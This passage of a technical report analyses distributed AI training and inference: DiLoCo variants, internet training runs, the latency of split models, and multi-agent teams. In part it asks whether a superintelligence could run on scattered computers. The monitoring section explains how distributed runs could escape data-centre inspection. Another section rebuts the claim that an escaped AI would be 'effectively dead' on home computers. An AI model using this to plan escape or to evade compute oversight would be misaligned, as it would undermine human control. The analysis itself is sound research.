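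The experiment also put large numbers of copies at an unusual disadvantage, because Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch the same size and divided it among the copies. With 128 copies of the smaller model, each copy trained on only about 4,000 tokens, or two passages of text, per step. A leading developer uses batches of tens of millions of tokens, so it could give each copy far more.

Larger models seem to tolerate extra copies better. Horoi and colleagues cite Charles and colleagues for this, and the 512-million-parameter results above are consistent with it. So are the results in *LACCO*, where Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes using DiLoCo with four copies. DiLoCo's loss was 0.9% higher than data parallelism's at 134 million parameters and 0.7% higher at 325 million, with practically no difference at 500 million.

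Long periods of solo work may harm larger models more. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, found that raising the number of inner steps from 100 to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. At the largest size, perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 17.5 with data parallelism, 18.7 with 100 inner steps and 28.2 with 1,000. However, they trained the smallest model on a different collection of text. With 1,000 inner steps, the largest model also exchanged updates only about 19 times in the whole run, and a longer run would allow more exchanges to correct differences between the copies. It is therefore unclear whether size itself explains the greater harm.

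### Learners that don't wait for one another

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, every copy still has to take part in each synchronisation, so one broken chip can stop all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which the Google team introduced in 2026, removes this requirement.

The system divides the chips into groups called *learners*. Each learner has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data. Software called the *syncer* keeps the shared parameters on separate, ordinary processors. After every inner step, learners report how many steps and tokens they have processed. The syncer collects the next fragment of the parameters from the learners that are ready, combines their changes and sends back the updated fragment. The learners keep training throughout, and a learner that misses a round picks up later updates when it returns.

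The syncer needs changes from a minimum number of learners, the *minimum quorum*, before it can combine them. In most of the experiments, this number was one. If there is time to spare, the syncer also waits briefly for changes from more learners. It gives more weight to changes from learners that have processed more tokens.

That short wait greatly improved the model's score in one test. Eight learners used two generations of Google's chips, and the slower ones trailed the faster ones by 18% even before the team added further differences in speed. Waiting for all eight wasted 16% of the chips' time. A quorum of one with no extra wait kept every chip busy, but the average score on tests with images fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, the chips stayed busy and the score recovered to 37.0. The learners therefore needed fairly frequent updates from most of the others, though not strict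 synchronisation.

The team compared eight decoupled learners with data parallelism at several model sizes. The scores below are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: data parallelism / decoupled | Images: data parallelism / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 / 64.9 | 50.6 / 52.1 |
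| 5 billion parameters | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |

A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters gave similarly close results. The Google team says its method matches data parallelism. This is fair for text but slightly overstated for images, where the decoupled models did a little worse in three of the four comparisons. Training the smallest model for longer removed the gap. Quality fell slightly with 16 learners instead of eight.

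The saving in bandwidth is much larger than any of these differences. The team simulated eight data centres training the 5-billion-parameter model, with each step taking one second. To keep the chips computing 90% of the time, data parallelism needs links of 183 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3, or 0.75 with 4-bit messages. If each step takes five seconds, 0.15 gigabits per second is enough, which is not much more than a good home connection.

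The team also ran a real test with a 12-billion-parameter model and eight learners in four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team admits the comparison was somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would arrange better links in advance.

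Much of the motivation for Decoupled DiLoCo is reliability. With 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, one fails about every 13 seconds. The team simulated this case and measured *goodput*, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training. A single learner that could shrink when chips failed and regrow afterwards had a goodput of 40%, and 16 independent learners had 86%. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. But if the simulated figures are roughly right, even a company with excellent links might prefer loosely connected groups of chips for a large enough system.

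### Approximate agreement and hidden communication

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, ask whether the copies ever need to have identical parameters. In *gossip* methods, each copy averages its parameters with a few others, often just one, so changes spread through the group over several rounds. A failed link then weakens one exchange instead of forcing all the copies to start again.

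One variant of DiLoCo divides synchronisation into two exchanges. In the first, the copies of the model average their parameters from the previous round while they train for the next one. In the second, which is optional, they stop training and average their newest changes in pairs. The method was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight copies, each on a single chip, and a simulation estimated how much of the time the chips would be busy if the links were slow.

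| Method, with 100 inner steps | Chips' time spent computing at 100 / 200 megabits per second | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1% / 1% | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo | 36% / 53% | 15.52 |
| Background exchange only | 56% / 100% | 15.91 |
| Background exchange and pairwise exchange | 36% / 66% | 15.60 |

Using the background exchange alone makes training much faster but the model slightly worse. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take 16 weeks this way, rather than the 29 weeks DiLoCo would need.

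LACCO, a method from Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, also has the copies communicate while they compute, but keeps them in exact agreement. It maintains two versions of the parameters, and the copies train from one while their changes to the other cross the network. On a 500-million-parameter model with four copies, the loss was about 0.1% above that of data parallelism, although the copies exchanged data only a thirtieth as often. On real hardware with links of half a gigabit per second, LACCO ran 1.89 times as fast as DiLoCo. At 5 gigabits per second it was only 7% faster, because communication caused little delay at that speed.

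Quality still fell as Kopyshevskiy and colleagues added copies. At 134 million parameters, LACCO's loss rose from 2.95 with two copies to 3.15 with 16, almost exactly as DiLoCo's did. Hiding communication removes the delay, but the copies still diverge while they train separately.

### Training over the public internet

Several groups have trained models on machines owned by different people and connected over the internet. One of the largest runs, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit messages. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. Epoch AI estimates from published test results that the model was about as capable as another trained with a similar amount of compute around the same time, so training over the internet can't have harmed it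 much.

Pluralis splits a model's layers among machines in a pipeline instead of giving each machine a full copy, and compresses the activations that pass between them by up to a hundred times. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and a slightly smaller one on volunteers' machines. Pipelines suit large models because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to send for each token but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

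In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about a three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre.

The compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for leading models. If both trends have continued, leading models would use about 350 times as much compute as such runs in October 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the gap would close about five and a half years after its estimate if the trends held, but it doubts that internet projects can keep growing so fast.

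Bandwidth probably won't be what limits training runs that synchronise rarely. Stronger compression and streaming could, in theory, let a run with INTELLECT-1's links use about 250 times as much compute. It is harder to persuade enough people to contribute hardware. If all the machines in Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had trained a model for 100 days at the project's peak, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what GPT-4's generation of models needed. People have assembled enough scattered hardware before when they were paid for it. The equipment that mines Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt.

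Leading companies can afford more efficient sites and links, so they have little reason to train this way. The 1,000-fold gap therefore reflects differences in funding more than any need for dense communication.

### Outdated copies and data made by search

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the work is writing attempts at problems. The model tries each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A machine that writes attempts needs a copy of the model, but it doesn't have to send back gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up a few dozen kilobytes, whereas the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

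The updated parameters still have to reach every machine, and downloading 64 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes almost an hour and a half. *Asynchronous* reinforcement learning lets machines keep writing attempts with an older version in the meantime, often two to five updates behind. A few updates change the model only slightly, so the older version's attempts are usually still useful. The training machines have to run these attempts through the current version before learning from them, which takes some extra computation.

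Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts from more than 800 machines. It discarded every group of attempts that had all earned the same score, because training relies on differences in score within a group. Each training step therefore required more attempts, and the machines that wrote them used four times as much compute as those that did the training. However, Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

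The essayist Gwern anticipated something similar in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024). He considered a future in which models learn mainly from the results of search, such as records of many attempts to solve a problem. Machines can usually explore the branches of a search separately, so training could then draw on many data centres or even the whole consumer internet, as the chess program Stockfish and the Go program Leela Zero already do. He thought giant data centres would still work well, but that their owners might have paid about 20% extra to put everything in one place.

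The argument holds only if the branches don't need to share discoveries and there is some way to recognise good results. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming meets both conditions fairly well. In a field where a discovery on one branch shows that most of the others are pointless, machines that rarely communicate would waste much of their computation.

Gwern also describes the opposite possibility, in which training becomes much more serial. A new method might learn best from one carefully chosen example at a time, with each example depending on what the model learned from the last. A single copy of the model on perhaps a few dozen chips would then do all the useful work, and extra chips would only add delay. If one company's chips completed each step 50 times faster than its rivals' chips, a run that took it half a year would take them 25 years. Gwern gave this scenario less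 than a 25% chance. It would put both scattered computers and giant data centres at a disadvantage, and would favour very dense communication within a small space.

### Monitoring that relies on data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI would have governments watch the few companies and sites able to train the most powerful models. Epoch AI points out that these proposals assume training over the internet will stay far behind. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, or a group of them joined by dedicated fibre, as in the 10-gigawatt design, but thousands of small contributors on ordinary connections would be much harder to find.

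The assumption matters less for rules that apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Those rules would still cover a scattered run in principle, but regulators would have to identify its participants to enforce them. Epoch AI concludes that regulators could not use data centres to control models small enough to be trained over the internet. For now, the most capable systems are too large for this, but a network the size of Folding@home could train a model that would have been among the leading ones a few years ago.

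Decoupled DiLoCo would let a single company spread a training run over several ordinary data centres without building unusual links between them. An inspector looking for enormous sites or new fibre could miss the run. Records of who owns large numbers of AI chips would still be useful, because the method barely reduces the number of chips needed.

### From learning to thinking

Evidence about how a model learns need not apply to how it runs afterwards. With DiLoCo, each copy contains the whole model and does all the calculations for the text it processes. In the Google experiments, each copy ran on a group of chips with fast links. After training, one such group can run the finished model by itself. The experiments reduced communication between copies that were learning the same thing, but not within each copy.

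Pluralis's pipelines come closer to splitting one mind across computers, because every token's calculation has to cross the internet. Microbatches keep most of the machines busy during training, but a single chain of thought would have to wait for every transfer between machines.

Unlike the results of much thinking, the results of learning can also be averaged. The copies begin each round with identical parameters and change them only a little, so averaging the new parameters usually gives a good model too. But if one detective suspects the butler and another suspects the gardener, their conclusions have no useful average, and they have to exchange reasons. Copies can also be slightly wrong for 500 steps without much harm, because the next synchronisation corrects them, whereas a mistake early in a proof can make everything after it worthless.

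These experiments bear directly on one part of the argument about superintelligence, in which Genewein and colleagues imagined a collective whose copies learn from different experiences and share what they learn as averaged gradients. DiLoCo's results suggest that occasional exchanges could be enough for this, at least with small numbers of copies. The evidence is much weaker for a collective of millions. The largest test used 128 copies of a very small model, and quality fell steadily as copies were added. The best comparisons on larger models used no more than 16 copies.

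The results are therefore evidence that a superintelligence could be trained across loosely connected computers, provided that each site can hold a whole copy of it and that it learns roughly as today's models do. They provide almost no evidence about whether its thinking could be split up.

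## Running one large model across many machines

A trained model that is too large for one chip is the closest existing case of a single train of thought spread over several units. Engineers have to divide such a model to run it, and they can time how long each token takes. Slow links slow each line of thought much more than they reduce the total amount of text the system can write in a given time.

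### How a divided model writes a token

A model handles a request in two stages. During *prefill*, it processes all the prompt's tokens at the same time. During *decoding*, it writes its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through every layer. Each layer saves some of its results for earlier tokens in a *KV cache* so it doesn't have to compute them again. Each layer's cache stays on the machine that holds the layer, so the machines don't need to send it to one another.

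Each token is part of the input for the next, so if ten machines each hold a tenth of the layers, the first can't start on token 501 until the last has produced token 500. The machines therefore work on a single conversation one at a time, and at least nine are idle at any moment. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) confirms that the delay grows as the model is split into more stages. The idle machines can process other conversations, but this doesn't make the first one faster.

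### A worked example with DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. An unofficial summary, *DeepSeek V4*, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168 numbers per token, both the same as in DeepSeek-V3.

In V3, a machine that finishes its group of layers passes on one list of 7,168 numbers for each token, or about 14 kilobytes at two bytes per number. V4 passes on several such lists for each token. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports four in the smaller version of V4, and the dimensions in DeepSeek's report imply four in V4-Pro too, so V4-Pro sends about 57 kilobytes per token. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second could carry about 520 tokens a second for V3 and about 130 for V4-Pro.

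Suppose ten home computers hold the layers of V4-Pro, and every message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. Each token needs nine messages to carry its activations from group to group, and a tenth to return the finished token to the first computer. For each message:

time = latency + data / bandwidth

The activations take 7.6 milliseconds to send, on top of the 50 milliseconds of latency. One trip round the circle takes about 0.57 seconds even if the arithmetic takes no time, so a single conversation gets slightly less than two tokens a second. But each conversation uses each link for only 7.6 milliseconds per trip, so more than 70 conversations could share the computers without slowing one another down if the arithmetic were fast enough. Together they would receive about 130 tokens a second.

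Reading a prompt depends much more on bandwidth. The activations for 10,000 tokens come to more than 570 megabytes, which would take over a minute to cross each boundary.

Engineers can also divide the arithmetic inside each layer, as in tensor parallelism. The machines must then pool their results about twice per layer, or 122 times per token. The table includes only latency, assuming one message delay per exchange.

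| How the model is divided | Delay per message | Waiting per token | Waiting in a 10,000-token chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of layers | 50 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Within every layer | 50 milliseconds | 6.1 seconds | 17 hours |
| Ten groups of layers | 10 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 second |
| Within every layer | 10 microseconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 12 seconds |

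Engineers nevertheless divide layers across chips when they want a model to reply quickly. According to *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026), memory limits the speed of decoding for a single user. Suppose each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of parameters, and a chip can read 4 terabytes a second. A single chip large enough to hold all the parameters would take 10 milliseconds per token. Ten chips holding different layers would take just as long, because they read their shares in turn. If the ten chips divided every layer, they could all read at once and finish in 1 millisecond, plus 1.2 milliseconds for the exchanges between them.

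Splitting by layers therefore helps a model fit into memory but doesn't make it think faster. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) likewise finds that fitting the parameters into memory is the only advantage of this method when running a model. To produce one line of thought faster than a single chip can, engineers have to divide the work inside the layers, which requires dense communication.

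### Measured speeds over the internet

*Petals* (2022) describes an early system for running models on other people's computers. A user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers and sends each token through them. Petals ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second on consumer hardware, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

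Newer systems mostly try to increase total output. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, tested one called BloomBee on graphics cards in California, New Jersey and Canada. Running a 30-billion-parameter model with 32 conversations at once, BloomBee generated 108 tokens a second in total, or only about 3.4 per conversation. Petals generated 89 tokens a second in total, and Helix, a system from 2025, generated 66. Because internet delays are long, Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for jobs that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

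Chen and colleagues also slowed the links between three identical machines in one cluster from 45 gigabits per second to 20 megabits. Ordinary decoding fell from 104 tokens a second to about 38. BloomBee raised this to 67 by compressing the activations and sending data for some conversations while computing others. Its total output was thus about a third lower than that of ordinary decoding with more than 2,000 times the bandwidth. The test reveals little about the effect of distance, because Chen and colleagues describe changing only the bandwidth, not the latency.

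In another test, BloomBee moved the KV cache from the graphics cards to the computers' ordinary memory, so the model fitted on two cards instead of three. Over the slowest links, this raised total output by 21.6% because each token made fewer hops.

Total output matters most when a company wants a lot of text and doesn't mind how long each piece takes. Epoch AI gives the example of SYNTHETIC-2, in which Prime Intellect produced training data by running models across scattered machines, with different layers on different machines.

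### Hardware for fast single streams

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post written when the H100 was NVIDIA's newest AI chip, explains why large models of that time wrote at most about 50 tokens a second. Each token required some 200 matrix multiplications in a row, and each multiplication had to take about 100 microseconds for the chip to run efficiently, so a token took about 20 milliseconds. The same hardware could serve many conversations during that time, so the limit applied only to tokens that depended on earlier ones.

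Faster links can raise the limit considerably. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only bottleneck. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles about 32 tokens at a time. Over InfiniBand, a network common in AI clusters, each chip can send 50 gigabytes a second. Sending the tokens to their experts and back takes about 121 microseconds, and each layer takes twice that because the system alternates between two batches. Over 61 layers, that is 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens a second.

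NVIDIA's NVL72 cabinet joins 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes a second. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens a second for this cabinet, which Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical. The calculation ignores latency. In one of the team's own servers, a tiny message took 3.3 microseconds to pass between chips. If the cabinet had the same latency, 122 delays per token would lower the limit to about 800 tokens a second.

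| System | Tokens per second in one conversation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM on Petals | About 1 | Measured |
| 30-billion-parameter model on BloomBee | 3.4 | Measured average over 32 conversations |
| DeepSeek-V3 on one server with a consumer graphics card | Nearly 20 | Reported by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V3 over InfiniBand | 67 | Theoretical limit |
| DeepSeek-V3 in an NVL72 cabinet | About 1,200 | Theoretical limit |

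Zhao and colleagues also suggest stacking memory directly on top of processors and using a whole silicon wafer as a single device. Both ideas would bring the parts of the system closer together.

### Mixture-of-experts models

V4-Pro sends each token to six of the 384 experts in a layer, plus one expert that processes every token, according to settings quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. If each home computer holds complete layers, routing tokens to experts adds no traffic between computers. But the unused experts still take up memory. With most parameters stored at four bits each, V4-Pro needs roughly 800 gigabytes, or 13 gigabytes per layer. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes could hold two layers, so the model would need 31 cards. At 50 milliseconds per hop, latency alone would be about a second and a half per token.

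Spreading each layer's experts over different home computers would be even slower. *DeepSeek-V4* counts three bytes of traffic per round trip to an expert for each of the 7,168 numbers that represent a token. With six experts in each of 61 layers, that comes to about 7.9 megabytes per token. Sending this over a 60-megabit link would take about a second, and the latency of the 122 exchanges, two per layer, would add six seconds.

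DeepSeek's report also says how much bandwidth chips need to avoid idling, which is one gigabyte per second for every 6.1 trillion operations they do per second. At that ratio, a 60-megabit link can keep up with only about 46 billion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what a gaming graphics card can do. Bandwidth above that ratio doesn't help, so DeepSeek advises chip designers not to add more.

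Mixture-of-experts models are well suited to running on a single machine because they need little arithmetic for their size. The server in the table cost about $10,000 and ran all of V3 about ten times as fast as the ten home computers in the example would run one conversation with V4-Pro. Someone building a scattered system could therefore put a whole copy of the model at each site and avoid sending activations over the internet.

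### Guessing several tokens ahead

*Speculative decoding* reduces the number of passes through a large model. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. The checking rule ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. *WANSpec* (2026), which applies the method over long-distance networks, says it can make generation two to three times as fast. DeepSeek's V3 model has a small added module that guesses one extra token. The guesses were right 80% to 90% of the time and made generation 1.8 times as fast.

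Over slow links, the method saves waiting time but sends more data, since the activations for every guess have to cross every boundary. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which the two effects cancel out. If arithmetic takes no time, their formula becomes:

break-even bandwidth = *B* × (*N* − *a*) × *D* / ((*a* − 1) × latency)

*B* is the number of conversations in a batch, *N* is the number of guesses sent for each conversation, *a* is the average number of tokens gained per pass, and *D* is the data per token. With V4-Pro's 57 kilobytes per token, eight guesses, three tokens gained per pass and 50 milliseconds of latency, one conversation breaks even at 23 megabits per second and a batch of 32 at about 730 megabits per second. On the ten home computers, a single conversation would speed up from 1.8 to 2.9 tokens a second, but a batch of 32 would slow down.

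The BloomBee experiments, which used 32 conversations, fit this pattern. Speculative decoding raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens a second in the fast cluster and made almost no difference at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it lowered output from 95 to 75 tokens a second, even though BloomBee sent only the most promising 40% of the guesses.

Guessing tokens ahead only partly makes up for network latency. If a draft model guesses each token correctly 80% of the time, a single sequence of guesses yields at most five tokens per pass on average, however long the sequence is. If each pass needs ten hops of 50 milliseconds, a conversation is still limited to ten tokens a second. A superintelligence might gain less, because a small model would have to predict what a much more capable one would write. But much of its text might be routine, and its draft model could also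 be very capable.

Diffusion language models, which revise many tokens in each pass, also send more data but wait fewer times. Suppose such a model had V4-Pro's dimensions and wrote 1,000 tokens in 32 passes on the same ten computers. Total latency would fall from over eight minutes to 16 seconds. However, each pass would send 57 megabytes across every boundary, so at 60 megabits per second the text would take about 37 minutes. At a gigabit per second it would take two and a half minutes, less than a third of the time an ordinary model would need. This somewhat favours the loosely connected view, since engineers can increase bandwidth more easily than they can reduce latency.

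### The claim that scattered computers can't run large models

People discussing AI risk online often say that an advanced AI could not run on scattered home computers because sending its activations between them would take too much bandwidth. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer predicts that an AI that escaped human control without access to specialised hardware would run so slowly that it would be "effectively dead".

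Bandwidth is a weak reason for this conclusion if each computer holds complete layers. An ordinary home connection could carry about 130 tokens a second for one of the largest open models, and people have been running smaller models over the internet since 2022. Bandwidth is a much stronger objection to spreading each layer's experts across computers, or to reading long prompts. Even when computers divide the arithmetic inside a layer, latency causes most of the delay. For V4-Pro on ten home computers, the 122 exchanges would take roughly half a second to send the data and six seconds of waiting for it to arrive.

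Latency therefore supports the claim better, but only for a single line of thought. A chain of ten million tokens would take about 66 days at 1.8 tokens a second, compared with a little over two hours at NVL72's theoretical limit. A scattered AI would be at a severe disadvantage in any contest that depended on thinking quickly. But "effectively dead" is too strong, because the AI would still write faster than most people type and could follow many lines of thought at once.

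Memory determines how many computers each copy needs, and therefore how many delays there are per token. If home computers gained memory as fast as models grew, the number of hops would stay about the same. But if home computers didn't change and a superintelligent model had 100 times as many parameters as V4-Pro, mostly because its layers were wider, a single layer would take up about 1.3 terabytes. No home computer could hold one, so the computers would have to split every layer between them and exchange data many times per token.

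Evidence from today's models suggests that one fast chain of thought needs dense communication, while a large amount of slower thinking can run on loosely connected machines. How far this evidence applies to a superintelligence depends on whether its thinking also requires many passes through a network too large for one machine.

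## Many agents that exchange text or internal states

If each site can hold a whole copy of a model, the links between sites only have to carry the messages the copies exchange. Today's agents nearly always exchange text, which takes very little bandwidth. Whether superintelligent thinking can be split across loosely connected computers therefore depends partly on whether agents that exchange text can do more than a single agent with the same computing power. It also depends on whether they would do much better still by sharing internal states.

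### Coordinators, debates and shared boards

The most common kind of team has a coordinator, an agent that divides the task, gives each part to a worker and combines the workers' reports. The workers don't talk to one another, so a round with 1,000 workers takes about 2,000 messages. In a debate, every agent answers the question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own, often for several rounds. With 1,000 agents, that means nearly a million answers to read per round. In a free exchange, agents write to one another or to a shared board whenever they have something to report.

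Bandwidth is rarely a problem in any of these arrangements. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 400 bytes a second, so a 100-megabit home connection could carry the text of about 30,000 agents. The computation needed for reading is a tighter limit, because a model does about as much arithmetic for each token it reads as for each token it writes. An agent that read everything 100 other agents wrote would use about 99% of its computation on reading. Keeping messages short therefore saves computation even when the links are fast.

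### A two-kilobyte message and a 74-megabyte cache

An agent that receives text has to start again from the words. As *KVMARK* (2026) points out, this discards all of the sender's internal representations. The fullest record of these is the sender's KV cache. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) gives a formula for its size, which for a single conversation is:

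cache size = 2 × tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each layer stores two lists of numbers per token, called keys and values.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that researchers often use in these experiments, has 36 layers and a width of 4,096. Groups of four attention heads share keys and values, so each layer stores only 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token. A 500-token message is about 2 kilobytes as text, while the cache for those tokens is about 74 megabytes, or 37,000 times as much. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection sends the text in less than a millisecond and the cache in about six seconds.

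The cache is much bigger than the text, but it doesn't necessarily contain more information. A model calculates its cache from the tokens it has read and written, so another copy of the model can rebuild the cache from the complete text. For 10,000 tokens, the text is about 40 kilobytes and the cache about 1.5 gigabytes. Sending this cache over the home connection would take two minutes. A computer that does 10 trillion operations a second could rebuild it in about 16 seconds. Inside a data centre, where a link may carry 50 gigabytes a second, sending the cache is faster.

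Agents usually send one another a short report rather than everything they have read and written, and the receiver never learns what the report leaves out. When a team that exchanges text does badly, it may be because its messages are too short rather than because they are in words.

### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most teams had four or fewer agents. The table shows how much higher or lower each team scored than the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

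| Task | One agent's score | Separate workers | Coordinator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing companies (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Finding facts across websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work with 16 tools (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Making objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

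In the remaining set, Terminal-Bench, agents operate a computer by typing commands. Separate workers did about 2% better than one agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19% worse.

The difference between company analysis and Minecraft fits the idea of serial depth. To judge a merger, one worker can read the news while another reads the companies' official filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, then places the blocks, then crafts the wall. A single agent did this in three turns. A team assigned one worker to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything useful.

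The system pasted the separate workers' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so their results look worse than they should and are a poor guide to how well independent attempts do with a good checker. Teams whose members checked one another's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent.

It is also unclear how well the experiment matched the computing power of single agents and teams. Kim and colleagues say that both used the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task on average. But they also report that teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents overall, with only a third as many successes per thousand tokens. That would mean these teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, their gains on company analysis are less impressive and their failures in Minecraft are worse. A budget of 4,800 tokens is also very small,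 at about seven pages of text. Dividing a task and reading reports uses up much of such a budget, but might use very little of one a thousand times larger.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help only when a single agent scored below about 45%. The office tasks were an exception, since debate helped even though a single agent scored 62.9%. Even if the rule holds in general, it isn't a strong argument against teams of superintelligent agents, because they would presumably form for problems that one agent couldn't solve alone.

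### More messages and more agents

Kim and colleagues report that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response by an agent. This is weak evidence that teams need no more communication than that, because it comes from only three kinds of team, and all three exchanged about 11 messages per task (messages per turn multiplied by number of turns). Teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between workers took 60% more turns than teams with only a coordinator and did no better, but they didn't exchange more messages, so the experiment can't show whether more messages would have helped.

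Adding agents eventually stopped helping. On the web tasks, Kim and colleagues tried teams of up to nine. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate worked best in smaller teams, and teams with a coordinator gained little beyond five agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams each agent used more, and the team's total kept rising. A larger team may still be worth the extra tokens if it builds something better.

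The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for a team of *n*:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives 157 turns for ten agents, whereas a single agent took about seven in the experiments. It is based on averages from small teams, so it can't predict how a million agents would behave, especially if they had several layers of coordinators.

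Genewein and colleagues worried that copies of one model would lack the varied expertise that makes human groups useful. Kim and colleagues ran a preliminary test with 13 teams that mixed different models. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model, but with debate they scored 2 points higher. Variety didn't help much here, but the mixed teams included weaker models, which makes it hard to separate the effects of variety and ability.

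### Better teamwork or more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product in which a coordinator sends workers to search the web. A team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test of research questions. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

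The team in this comparison used more computing power than the single agent. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, another test of web research, differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

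Using more tokens at once is still valuable. Each worker has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account, so a team can read far more at once than a single agent can. Anthropic reports that running three to five workers at the same time, each using several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. This is good evidence that tasks made up of many separate searches can be split across loosely connected agents, because the workers only have to send back short reports.

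Anthropic also says that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, and it puts most programming in this group. Early versions of its system started 50 workers for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with too many updates. Too little communication also caused problems. When the coordinator gave vague instructions, one worker studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

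### One chain of thought cut into messages

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled computing power more strictly, by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens in a chain of thought. The questions required finding several facts in succession, such as which film won a certain prize, who directed it and where the director was born. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

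| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Several attempts and a judge |
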